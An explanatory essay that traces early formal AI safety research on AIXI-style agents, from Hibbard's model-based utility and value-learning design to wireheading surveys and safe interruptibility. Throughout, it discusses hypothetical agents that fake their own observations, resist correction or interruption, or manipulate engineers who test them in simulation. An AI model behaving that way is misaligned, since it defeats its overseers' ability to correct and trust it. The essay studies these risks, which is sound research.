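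Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked this out for a wide class of utility functions. They were partly motivated by safety, reasoning that if AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people gave it, it makes sense to study agents whose final goals designers can set directly. They also noted that next-token prediction has become the main way to pre-train leading AI systems, although reinforcement learning still plays a part.

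The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the cautious agent does better. Under this reading, the designers must assign a value to each possible death. They can get this badly wrong, since an agent whose rewards are all negative will prefer to die.

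Wyeth and Hutter thought it just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance, since the program has only stopped predicting and has not predicted death. Suppose 0.8 of the agent's probability leads to a history worth 0.9, and the other 0.2 belongs to a program that stops predicting. If the missing probability means death and the designers value that death at 0.5, the action is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which in effect assumes the worst continuation still possible. If that continuation is worth 0, the action is worth 0.72.

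For AIXI's usual discounted rewards, they prove that the Choquet integral gives the same value as Hutter's recursion, so the standard agent is a special case. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of dying, and they find that interpreting it as ignorance is slightly better behaved computationally. They also prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function. This result covers Dewey's value learner, because the bracket in formula (2) is a utility function that depends on finitely many steps and is therefore continuous, but the designers would still have to supply P₂.

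## Can goals be tied to a model of the world, and to the people in it?

Dewey's value learner needs a rule for judging which utility function is right, and he did not supply one. Hibbard began with the easier case where the designers can already describe the goal and only have to stop the agent from faking success. Most of Ring and Orseau's agents fake success because their utility depends on what they observe, and the delusion box lets them observe anything. Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead. Later in 2012 he extended the idea to a model that includes people and their values.

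He got the idea from observing his own thinking. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen. Because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting, and he judged them to be reasonably happy without observing them. A film on television would change what he saw and heard, but it wouldn't change his beliefs about his dogs, because he knew that films were make-believe.

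### Utility from hidden states

Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It infers a model of the environment from its history, and then it calculates utility from the model's internal states:

```
(1)  q0    =  the program q with the largest  P(h | q) · ρ(q)
(2)  u(h)  =  sum over all z of  P(z | h, q0) · u_q0(h, z)
```

In line 1, P(h | *q*) is the probability that program *q* would produce the observations in the history, given the agent's actions, and ρ(*q*) is the program's prior weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. The agent keeps only the program with the highest product of the two, while AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. AIXI's programs are also deterministic, but Hibbard's can make random choices.

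Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 produces this record with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Another program lists the three digits and produces the record with certainty. If the list makes that program four bits longer than the random one, its weight is 1/16 as large, and the agent prefers the random program by 0.128 to 0.0625. If the list adds only two bits, the agent prefers the program with the list by 0.25 to 0.128.

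Line 2 deals with the parts of the model the agent cannot see. Each *z* is one possible sequence of the program's internal states, and u_q0(*h*, *z*) is the utility the designers assign to it. The agent averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each *z* given the history. The result, *u*(*h*), goes into the same three-line recursion the other universal agents use.

For the cleaning robot, one hidden state might be whether the floor is clean. Suppose the robot's evidence gives a 0.3 probability that it is, and the robot then programs the delusion box to show a clean floor. A utility function that depends on the picture returns 1. The model-based function still returns 0.3, because the history records that the robot programmed the box, and the model predicts a picture of a clean floor whether or not the floor is clean. Hibbard saw no conflict with Ring and Orseau's results, because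 their agents score observations alone and so cannot allow for how their own actions affected those observations.

The agent should score possible futures with its current model. If it scored each future with the model it would have by then, it could raise its score by feeding itself evidence that the floor is always clean. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard therefore gives the utility function two arguments. One is the history so far, which determines the model, and the other is the longer history to be scored.

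### An agent that must guess what it cannot see

Hibbard tested the idea on a small environment with three hidden variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each either true or false. They change at every step:

```
new s  =  (old r) xor (old v),  except that with probability 0.01 it flips
new r  =  old s
new v  =  old r
```

Here "xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent normally sees *s* and *v* but never sees *r*. At each step it names a value, and its utility is 1 if the value matches *r* and 0 otherwise. It can also use a delusion box, which replaces what it sees with values the agent chooses.

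Apart from the flips, *s* repeats the pattern 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 stands for true. (If all three variables are false, they stay false until a flip restarts the pattern.) The agent has to learn this pattern, and also that *r* exists. The two visible variables have only four combinations, too few to represent a seven-step cycle alone. If the agent blinds itself for a few steps and then looks again, the cycle has usually moved on by the right number of steps, so its position must be stored somewhere the agent cannot see. Hibbard wrote a program that tried all 1,458 candidate rule sets of the shortest workable form, and only the rules above reproduced the cycle. He thought the agent was very likely to learn them, but not certain to, because random flips might coincide with the agent's actions.

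The designers cannot mention *r* in the utility function, because the agent starts without a model. Hibbard has them refer to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent matches this description to *r* once it has learned the rules.

An agent that can see names *r* correctly every time, because *r* is always the previous value of *s*, which it has just seen. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts its success rate at 0.99, but this counts flips that the agent has already observed.) A blind agent has to run the cycle forward from memory, and it misses any flips. A missed flip travels round the cycle with the other values and affects *r* in 4 of every 7 steps. If *m* is the number of blind steps at which a flip would have changed the present value of *r*, the blind agent's guess is right whenever an even number of those flips happened. The probability of this is (1 + 0.98^*m*)/2.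 Hibbard gives only the long-run figure of 0.5, but the rest follow from his rules:

| Steps spent blind | *m* | Probability of naming *r* correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 700 | 400 | 0.50 |

Even one blind step lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.01 on the following step, and the box provides no benefit, so the agent doesn't use it. An agent whose goal was to see *s* and *v* both true would use the box at every step.

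In Hibbard's other example, the agent can observe a variable but has to predict its value one step ahead. The variable holds its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, which averages 0.875. If it stays blind, it averages 0.5. Looking increases its utility only once every four steps, when the new value appears, so the agent looks then and is indifferent to blinding itself on the other three.

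### What the examples leave open

Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. In both examples, the agent can guess the hidden variables but not affect them, so the examples do not show what it would do if it could change what it values.

He also says that the argument fails in a deterministic world, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking and so places no value on seeing. He replies that the real universe is random. This failure is milder than wireheading, because a robot with a perfect model gains nothing by blinding itself and still has to clean the floor. The danger is that a robot will wrongly believe its model is perfect and stop looking for evidence against it.

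Keeping only one model makes this more likely. If one program has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, Hibbard's agent plans as if the 0.6 program were certainly true, and gives no value to finding out which is right. AIXI keeps both, so it explores without a separate exploration step. Hibbard adds exploration through a training period in which the agent uses a different utility function, such as that of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker. The designers or the agent must judge when the model is good enough to end the training.

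At first Hibbard knew of no algorithm that could find the best program in line 1. Later that year, his *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* gave one for programs with finite memory. For any finite history, there is a program that reproduces it by listing it. If that program is *n* bits long, every longer program must score lower, because the listing already fits the history perfectly. The agent therefore need only try programs of up to *n* bits. If *n* is 100, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of them, so any real agent would have to approximate.

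The most serious limit is that the designers' description of the goal must match something in the learned model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy. The designers could supply text, pictures and recordings of him, but the agent must still find him in its model and decide what counts as his health. Hibbard assumes some algorithm does this matching. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, and if several things match, the goal is ambiguous. If the wrong thing matches, the agent pursues the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky had warned with his smiley-face example.

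Errors in the model can also be worse than wireheading. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

### Learning about people before acting

Even an accurate match is not enough. An agent that wants John Smith healthy might lock him in a clinic for life, because its utility function leaves out everything else he values. Hibbard was responding to Omohundro and Bostrom, who had argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI that only wants to calculate π destroys humanity to get more computing power. Hibbard objected to calling these reasons "drives" or "goals", since in the theory an agent's only motivation is its utility function. An agent takes resources from people only if that increases its utility, so he wanted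 a utility function that falls when people are worse off.

But people cannot write their values down accurately. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard draws a comparison with machine translation, where programs that learned from large amounts of text did better than programs built on linguists' rules. A machine could likewise learn values from how people behave, but it would have to be powerful to do so, and it would not be safe until it had learned them.

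Hibbard divides the work between two agents. An observing agent watches people for a period that its designers choose, finds the most probable model using line 1, and reports it. An acting agent then uses that model to choose its actions. An accurate model has to cover how people respond to a machine's actions, but the observing agent must not act, so many "surrogate" agents talk to people on its behalf. These are safe agents of about human ability. In the book, each deals with one person and doesn't communicate with the others, so none learns how society as a whole works.

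Hibbard proves that the observing agent will report its model accurately and take no other action. The agent scores a candidate model only by the model's prior weight and its fit to a completed history, so nothing in the report can change the score. The agent also makes no predictions, so it cannot choose a report for its effect on readers. Hibbard concedes that the result may look obvious. The proof does not cover the surrogates. He assumes that engineers can build a safe agent of human ability for every person, which is a large part of what the design is supposed to achieve.

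### Asking modelled people to rate the future

The model contains a version of each person, and the acting agent can talk to these modelled people through the same channel the surrogates used. To score a possible future, the agent asks each of them to rate it between 0 and 1. This lets the agent get ratings of far more futures than a real person could consider.

Hibbard has the agent ask people as they were when it started, rather than as they will be in that future. If it asked the future people, it could raise its score by altering them, which is why he had withdrawn his 2001 proposal. The agent runs two copies of the model, one at the starting moment and the other at the end of the possible future. The person in the starting copy explores the future world for a short time through pictures and sound, and then rates it. Altering people's brains no longer scores higher than improving their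 lives, because the unaltered people see what they would become and give it a low rating, say 0.1.

The ratings are combined as follows:

```
(3)  u_q0(h′, z′)  =  1/|D| · sum over all d in D of  f( d's rating of z′, as d was at the start )
```

*D* is the set of people alive when the acting agent starts, *h′* is a possible future history, and *z′* is the sequence of hidden states behind it. The function *f* rises with a person's rating, but more slowly at higher ratings, so helping someone badly off counts for more. For example, if *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − *x*²)/2, raising a person's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065.

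Each part of the design blocks a particular failure:

| Choice | Failure it blocks |
|---|---|
| The observing agent does not act | A powerful machine acts before it knows what people value |
| Surrogates act for it | The model leaves out how people respond to machines |
| Modelled people rate whole futures | Designers forget something when they write a list of values |
| Ratings use people's values at the start | The agent alters people so that they are easier to satisfy |
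| Only people alive at the start count | The agent creates new people who are easy to satisfy |
| *f* flattens as ratings rise | The agent neglects the worst off |
| The discount is close to 1 | The agent accepts later harm for a quick gain |

If the agent counted everyone alive in the future, it could raise the average life rating in a population of 10 from 0.7 to 0.97 by adding 90 easily pleased people who rated their lives at 1.

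The designers draw up the list D by hand, and nothing in the mathematics stops them from listing only themselves. Hibbard thought the key question was whether the utility function would be democratic or serve a few people. He also admitted that the design is "intrusive and manipulative", since it has to watch everyone closely enough to predict their opinions, but he expected the same of any superhuman AI.

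### Could the agent still cause extinction?

Hibbard says he cannot prove that the acting agent avoids every unintended behavior, but he claims that "no unintended instrumental action will cause human extinction". He argues that every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible rating, so the utility function does too.

Hibbard had made a similar argument in April 2012 in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, writing that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that the ability to learn human values does not give a machine a motive to act on them. He compared giving the first superintelligent AI that motive to making the first atomic bomb "explode in the shape of an elephant". The two-stage design partly meets this objection by putting people's ratings into the utility function, which is the source of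 the agent's motivation. But Muehlhauser had also said that the harder task was building a machine that could pursue such a utility function at all, and the design does not include a method for doing this.

Even if the machine works exactly as described, the claim about extinction doesn't follow, because an agent that maximizes expected utility will risk a terrible outcome if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose people would rate the future at 0.6 if the agent did nothing, 0.9 if it tried an ambitious plan that succeeded, and 0 if the plan failed and caused extinction. Using the plain average, the agent goes ahead if the chance of extinction is below one in three. With the function *f* above, it goes ahead if the chance is below about 24%.

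Few people would accept those odds, but the agent only asks them to rate one future at a time and weighs the odds itself. To make it refuse a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, they would have to rate doing nothing at more than 0.999 times their rating of the plan's success. That would leave almost no room on the scale to distinguish a good future from a poor one. Hibbard's argument shows that the agent would not choose certain extinction, but it does not rule out a plan that risks extinction.

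The agent also avoids only the disasters that its model predicts. Hibbard relies on a superhuman AI to predict outcomes better than people do, though he accepts that it cannot predict them perfectly.

The rating procedure also brings back a form of self-delusion. In Hibbard's small environment, the agent took *r* directly from its model. Here, the modelled person sees the future through the same channel the agent uses to observe the world. If the agent had covered its cameras with pleasant photographs in that future, the person would see the photographs. Hibbard hopes that a person who can explore freely will learn a lot about people's health, freedom and happiness. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he writes that the alternative is to extract values from the model without using this channel, and that "we do not know how to do that".

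### Minorities, the dead and changing values

Hibbard also claims that the acting agent will do nothing that a large majority of people would abhor. This gives a minority less protection. Suppose the agent can either treat everyone equally, so that all rate the future at 0.8, or sacrifice 5% of people, who rate it at 0, to bring the others up to 0.9. Sacrificing the 5% gives a higher plain average, 0.855 compared with 0.8, and still scores higher with the function *f* above, 0.898 compared with 0.88. A more sharply curved *f* would reverse the decision, so the minority's protection depends on which curve the designers choose.

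Hibbard had told Muehlhauser that the hardest problem was that some groups want others dead or subjugated. He said designers might have to filter such wishes out of the values they gave an AI, which formula (3) does not do.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers a stronger safeguard from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Under this rule, known as maximin, the agent would maximize the lowest rating instead of the average, so it would refuse to sacrifice the 5%. Hibbard rejects maximin because the agent would help only the least satisfied person and might never be able to satisfy them. He thinks voters would not accept this, since even the most progressive societies help other citizens too. He compares the function *f*, a compromise between the average and the minimum, to progressive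 taxation.

Death is another difficulty for maximin. Hibbard gives the dead a rating of 0, a safeguard he kept from his earlier proposal. If three people rate the future at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63. Killing the third person would raise the average to 0.9 if the dead were left out, and lower it to 0.6 if they counted as 0. But under maximin, a single death that the agent could not prevent would fix the lowest rating at 0, and nothing the agent did for anyone else could raise it.

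The values people hold at the start also go out of date. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He has the agent relearn its model and people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, and suggests that the people already on the list could decide by consensus who should join it. In 2012 he noted that his proof about self-modification did not cover these updates, because they are part of the agent's definition and not actions it chooses. By the time of the book he had seen the worse problem that an agent maximizing its present utility function has a reason to remove the updates from its own program, just as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent refuses a correction.

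His answer was the "self-modeling agent", which calculates from its record how well each past action turned out, using the values people held just before the action. From this it learns to predict the value of its next action, instead of scoring the future with its present utility function. Because the updates are part of the record, the agent learns to expect them and has less reason to remove them.

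This agent could still gain by changing people's values, so Hibbard adds a filter. The agent compares how people would rate an action's results by their values before the action and by their values afterward. If the later rating is higher, say 0.8 instead of 0.5, the action counts as 0.

The filter does not distinguish between causes of a rise in the ratings, so a school that taught people to enjoy music would fail the test, as would brain surgery. In the strictest version, if people became more contented for an unrelated reason, every action the agent had taken beforehand would also count as 0. Hibbard offers two looser versions, based on the average change in the ratings and on their trend, but does not choose among the three.

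Hibbard also meant the self-modeling agent to cope with limited computing power. An agent cannot work out what it would decide with a bigger computer without having that computer, but it can learn from experience how much extra computing has helped. He cites a study which found that a chess program's rating could be predicted from how many moves ahead it searched. To give the agent this experience, he adds a stage in which its designers force upgrades, damage and self-defense on it before it chooses its own actions.

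### Trying out an agent in a simulated world

The November 2015 edition of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* lists eight parts of the design, including the utility function, the filter and a way to make random choices when another agent might predict the AI's moves. Hibbard calls this complexity a weakness and writes that such a proposal is likely to contain errors, with little prospect of proving it ethical. He therefore wanted engineers to test any design before using it, with a system he had described in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012).

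The system turns the observing agent's model of the real world into a simulation. Engineers put the agent they want to test into the simulation and let it act for a set time. They then explore the result on a screen, panning and zooming as in Google Earth and moving back and forth in time. Hibbard had experience with such displays from Vis5D, a program that lets scientists explore weather simulations. The simulation would show the engineers what kind of world the agent would try to bring about, though Hibbard does not claim that it would forecast the future.

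The agent might work out that it was being tested in a simulation. If its goal were not limited to the simulated world, it might then use its simulated actions to influence the engineers and get what it wanted in the real world. Hibbard therefore requires its goal to refer only to the simulated world. Even then, the agent could leave a message in the simulation offering to work for the engineers in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favor. To prevent this, the engineers must not look at the simulation until it has finished.

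The model includes chance, so the engineers would run the simulation many times and compare the results. But 100 runs have less than a 10% chance of including a disaster that happens in one run out of 1,000. They would also have to recognize bad futures, including any that the agent had arranged to look good.

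## Who read this work, and what did it change?

Orseau and Ring won a prize for AI theory in 2011, and Hibbard's two-stage design won one for AI safety in December 2012. Most early readers were researchers who met at the AGI conferences or supporters of the Singularity Institute, two small and overlapping groups. Other AI researchers learned of the ideas later, more often through the people who had worked on them than through the papers.

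### The prizes

Orseau and Ring won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize at the AGI-11 conference in August 2011 for their papers on self-modification and the delusion box, according to *Prizes*, the conference's own record. The judges praised them for narrowing the gap between the mathematical theory and the building of real systems, and did not mention safety. Dewey's paper covered danger to people more than either of theirs did, and it won none of the conference's three prizes for papers. In 2012 Orseau and Ring received the Kurzweil award for best idea, which was also a prize for theory. They shared it with researchers at IIIM, an Icelandic institute, whose paper was about how an intelligent machine should direct its attention, according to the institute.

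The Singularity Institute offered its own $1,000 prize for the next conference, held in Oxford in December 2012. The call for papers, the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*, named it the Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper. Hibbard won it for *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Four years earlier, Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had cited Hibbard's 2001 proposal in print as an example of technical failure.

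The same newsletter announced Hibbard as one of the institute's four new research associates, so the prize shows that people already worried about AI valued his work, but it is little evidence of what anyone else thought. Hibbard told his university that he was not trying to create AI, which he expected IBM, Google or the US military's research agency to do (Hobson, 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). He compared himself to people who study climate change, an unintended consequence of industry and warm houses.

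### How the Singularity Institute used the results

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that no moral theory yet written down would be safe to give to an extremely powerful machine that took it literally. A machine told to minimize suffering, for example, might painlessly kill everyone. Their argument depends on the machine caring about the state of the world, and two of their footnotes use the 2011 papers to support that assumption.

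Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a machine with a utility function over states of affairs, for which they cite Dewey and Hibbard. In one footnote they exclude reinforcement-learning agents from the discussion because such an agent may wirehead, citing Dewey as well as Ring and Orseau. In the other they reject Legg's formula as a full measure of intelligence because it tests agents only on collecting reward.

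They also suggest that a reinforcement-learning agent might never become superintelligent, since it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. That is a fair description of the learning programs of 2012, but Ring and Orseau's mortal reward-seeker does protect its code. An agent like that could be as dangerous as the machines in the chapter, and a reader who accepted the footnote's claim would stop thinking about such agents.

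By the end of 2012 the institute wanted to do more than cite such work. Muehlhauser wrote in its newsletter that the institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement and would put a much larger share of its money into research from 2013. Benja Fallenstein, another of the new associates, later worked with Soares to study self-improving machines using Orseau and Ring's space-time model.

### Are human values easy to learn?

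Muehlhauser's published dialogue with Hibbard ran from April to July 2012. They began by agreeing that AGI was likely this century and that it posed risks to the survival of humanity. They disagreed about how hard it would be to give a machine human values.

Hibbard thought the Singularity Institute too pessimistic. He argued that people who live close to one another for years learn each other's values, so machines much more intelligent than people should be able to as well. AIXI learns a model of the whole world, and human values are part of the world. Muehlhauser accepted that a superintelligent machine could learn human values but denied that it would have any motive to act on them.

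In May, Muehlhauser went further and argued that nobody knew what the instruction to learn human values and satisfy them meant. It was unclear whether "human" included infants, people with heavily enhanced brains, or minds copied into computers. It was also unclear whether a person's values are what the brain's reward system encodes or what the person would want after some process of reflection. He said he couldn't explain what he meant by these words in conversation, let alone encode it in a utility function.

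Hibbard acknowledged that people's values are hard to turn into a utility function. Their preferences often break the laws of probability, and they change with experience, since "propaganda works". But he thought a range of imperfect solutions would do, because any utility function built from people's values would give human extinction the worst possible rating.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard then argued over three objections to this. Muehlhauser said that most people consider some fates worse than death, and Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal". Muehlhauser pointed to philosophers who think it would be better if nobody existed, and Hibbard replied that natural selection does not produce beings who generally want that. The third objection was that a powerful machine might follow "don't let humans die" literally, in a way nobody wanted.

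The last one is the most serious. If the definition of a human includes software copies, a machine could scan everyone, destroy their bodies and count no deaths. Hibbard's prize-winning paper, published later that year, has a partial answer that he did not give in the dialogue. In it, people listed by the machine's designers rate each possible future, so those people decide whether a copy counts as survival, and the designers don't need to define "human". The designers would still need to build a machine that could find those people in its model of the world and work out how they would rate each future.

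Hibbard attributed the remaining disagreement to "our different intuitions" and said that if he had a proof he would publish it. He never persuaded Muehlhauser that an AI serving a small group was the greater worry. Muehlhauser was just as worried about well-meaning builders who didn't take unintended consequences seriously.

### Orseau on the risk

Muehlhauser also interviewed Orseau, in September 2013. Orseau had by then shown that several kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves or resist modification, but in the interview he mostly described dangers to the machine itself. He told MIRI that future AGIs would probably face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification attempts", and that their designers should not assume code and memory are safe from the outside world. He said a robot might lose its memory in a collision, as people do, and that hiding how the memory works would only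 delay an attacker.

Orseau did not discuss harm to people in the 2013 interview, but Muehlhauser didn't ask him about it. The questions were about wireheading, the boundary between agent and world, and which research might lead to AGI. The interview is therefore weak evidence that Orseau was unconcerned about harm. He did present the work as part of a theory of general intelligence, which is also how the AGI-11 judges had read it.

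### A first survey

Yampolskiy submitted a survey of wireheading in April 2013, less than two years after the AGI-11 papers. It covered the results of Ring, Orseau, Dewey and Hibbard, along with about nine proposed remedies, including Armstrong's indifference, a hidden reward function, and competition in which agents that wirehead die out.

Yampolskiy's list of real cases was much shorter. It had two, both from Lenat's program Eurisko. In one, a rule change made the program do nothing all night. In the other, Eurisko produced a rule that searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it earned a very high rating without contributing anything.

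Most of the researchers Yampolskiy quoted believed that an agent able to foresee the results of changing itself would choose not to wirehead. He disagreed, because no real agent can foresee them perfectly. If it judges 99% of its self-modifications correctly, he wrote, one in 100 will be unsafe, and a machine making trillions of decisions per second will go astray as soon as someone turns it on. That conclusion is too strong, because very few of those decisions would be about self-modification. But the chance of getting even 500 modifications in a row right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A machine that tested changes on a copy of itself could improve those odds if it could recognize a bad result.

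The survey also misstates one of the results it collects. Yampolskiy writes that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the delusion box to modify its code, but in Ring and Orseau's paper the box changes the agent's inputs, not its code. Someone who knew the work only from the survey would have missed the finding that an agent can fake its inputs while protecting its code.

### Outside the AGI conferences

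The survey appeared in a special volume of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The volume collected papers from a conference on the risks of AGI, held in Oxford alongside AGI-12. The organizers accepted 11 of 39 submissions. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, estimated that about 150 people attended the main AGI meeting and that the vast majority also came to the one on risk.

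That was a large share of a small field. Müller wrote that nearly all actual work in AI was on specialized technology, far removed from general ability. The theorems were about agents, and researchers who built face recognizers weren't building agents. Orseau likewise thought his space-time model was "probably not very relevant for applied machine learning". He put recurrent deep neural networks last in his list of the kinds of machine learning that might one day lead to thinking machines, with the words "let's get bold".

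Müller also worried about how the subject looked. He considered the word "singularity" discredited among academics, and noted that none of the volume's authors used it for the future of AI. He wrote that because nobody knew what form a general AI would take, studying its risks was "at danger to look more like theological speculation" than like science. Hibbard complained to Muehlhauser that the experts who spoke in public considered only the risk of AI escaping human control, which they did not take seriously, and ignored the risk of a few people using AI to dominate everyone else.

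Some of the work reached mainstream venues before 2015, though mostly the parts about learning. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter presented their improved knowledge-seeking agent at a conference on learning theory in 2013, as a result about exploration. Bostrom introduced general readers to Dewey's value learner in *Superintelligence* in 2014. The safety papers reached one of the field's large general conferences in January 2015, when workshops at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included Armstrong's paper on value selection and the paper on corrigibility he wrote with Soares and others. The Future of Humanity Institute lists both as workshop papers, which carry less weight than papers in the main program.

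Academic work on AI risk had appeared before these papers, some of it formal and in better-known places. At the 1994 AAAI conference, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni presented *The First Law of Robotics*, about software agents that do damage while carrying out orders. In their example, a program told to reduce disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files to do it. They defined conditions that a planning program must not disturb, and others that it must restore when it finishes. Omohundro published his argument about basic drives in 2008, and Chalmers analyzed the intelligence explosion in a philosophy journal in 2010. Hibbard still came close to claiming that the theory as a whole had made AI risk a subject academics could publish on. In 2012 he said that the AGI conferences and their journal had become "respectable publication venues" for the mathematics of AGI, and hoped that young researchers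 would take up safety there.

So the subject was already publishable. The AIXI papers added a way of arguing about very intelligent agents that a skeptical referee could check line by line, without accepting any forecast about when such agents would exist. This approach was still uncommon in Müller's volume. Besides Yampolskiy's survey, only one of its nine papers, on how an AIXI-like agent could learn values, clearly continued it. The others covered subjects such as failed predictions, machine ethics and the moral status of simulated brains.

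Hibbard thought his prize paper had been "largely forgotten". He wrote this in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), after Russell published a book proposing machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from human behavior. Hibbard saw the book's agreement with his paper as a form of vindication. He also considered it a weakness that his paper cited no research on inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behavior, which Russell had helped to start. This may help to explain why the paper was neglected, since people in that field had little reason to come across it.

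The two designs are less alike than Hibbard suggests. Russell's machine stays uncertain about people's preferences while it acts, which gives it a reason to ask and to accept correction. Hibbard's agent acts on the single most probable model. Any preference that model rules out has zero probability until the agent next relearns its model, although Hibbard says his agent meets Russell's demand to give every possible preference some probability.

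### Where the people went

Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, before the AGI-11 papers existed, so his interest in safety cannot have come from them. Orseau had left AgroParisTech for DeepMind by 2016. Dewey went to the Future of Humanity Institute, and Müller names him among those who helped run the 2012 conference. Dewey later became a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from advanced AI. Hibbard stayed at Wisconsin as an emeritus scientist.

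Hutter's students went furthest into safety research. Leike finished his doctorate in 2016, worked at DeepMind, led alignment research at OpenAI, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Everitt was a student in Stockholm when AGI-11 gave him a prize to cover his travel. He then did his doctorate with Hutter and joined DeepMind to work on safety. Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019.

Careers show where people worked but not which papers influenced them, and several of these people would probably have joined large AI companies anyway. Two later surveys are better evidence that the subject had moved with them. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a map of research topics drawn up for a conference, included universal algorithmic intelligence among the foundations of the field. Hutter had given safety problems one paragraph in 2005, but in *AGI Safety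 Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) surveyed what they called an emerging field. They also published a version at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the oldest general AI conferences.

### Safe interruption

Of the later papers, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which Orseau wrote at DeepMind with Armstrong, follows most directly from the early ones. It is about a learning agent that people sometimes have to stop, and that might learn to avoid being stopped. It combines Orseau's interest in agents that others can modify with Armstrong's idea of making an agent indifferent to an off switch.

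Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which matters more. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. Suppose sorting earns 0.6 and fetching a box earns 1, but half the time the person overrides the robot once it is outside and makes it return with nothing, for a reward of 0. Whether the robot learns to stay indoors depends on how it estimates the value of being outside. Two standard learning methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, do this differently:

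| Method | How it values being outside | Value | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | By the actions it actually took there, forced ones included | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | Stay in and sort |
| Q-learning | By the best action available there | 1 | Go out and fetch |

The Q-learning robot does not learn to avoid the person, because being forced to return does not change its estimate of how good fetching is. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa is too if it learns from the action it would have chosen without the override. The interruptions may become more frequent over time, but only slowly, because the robot must still get enough chances to try everything.

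They also proved that an ideal agent for all computable deterministic environments can be made safely interruptible. Because AIXI may stop exploring too early, they started instead from an agent by Lattimore and Hutter that keeps exploring.

The result guarantees only that interruptions will not distort what the agent learns to do. It gives the agent no reason to keep the button working, and neither did Armstrong's earlier indifference method. Orseau and Armstrong left another problem for later work. If people stop a robot every night at 2 a.m., it should not resist, but it should plan for the interruption and avoid starting jobs it cannot safely leave half done.

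## Do these results apply to the AI systems built since?

Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learns from experience, and so do most AI systems built since. A language model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict text. Then they set it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the numbers so that the kinds of output that scored well become more likely. The score is a reward, but Hutter's AIXI uses reward differently. It calculates how much reward each action will bring and takes the best one. Developers use rewards to adjust a network after it acts, and this training doesn't require the finished network to calculate rewards at all.

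### What AIXI has that a trained network lacks

AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so small imitations of it give a poor idea of what it would do. In Aslanides' browser program, the agents moved around a grid of 100 squares and planned each move by sampling 600 possible futures, usually six steps long. Longer plans need exponentially more samples. The agent in the 2011 arguments considers every future up to its horizon, so it notices any chance to tamper with its reward, however well hidden.

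The arguments also assume the agent has explored enough to know about that chance. Aslanides ran Q-learning on the same kind of grid, with the agent taking a random action 5% of the time. In 200 steps it rarely found the square that dispensed ordinary reward, and its average reward was still negative at the end. A learner like that could easily miss a tampering square too.

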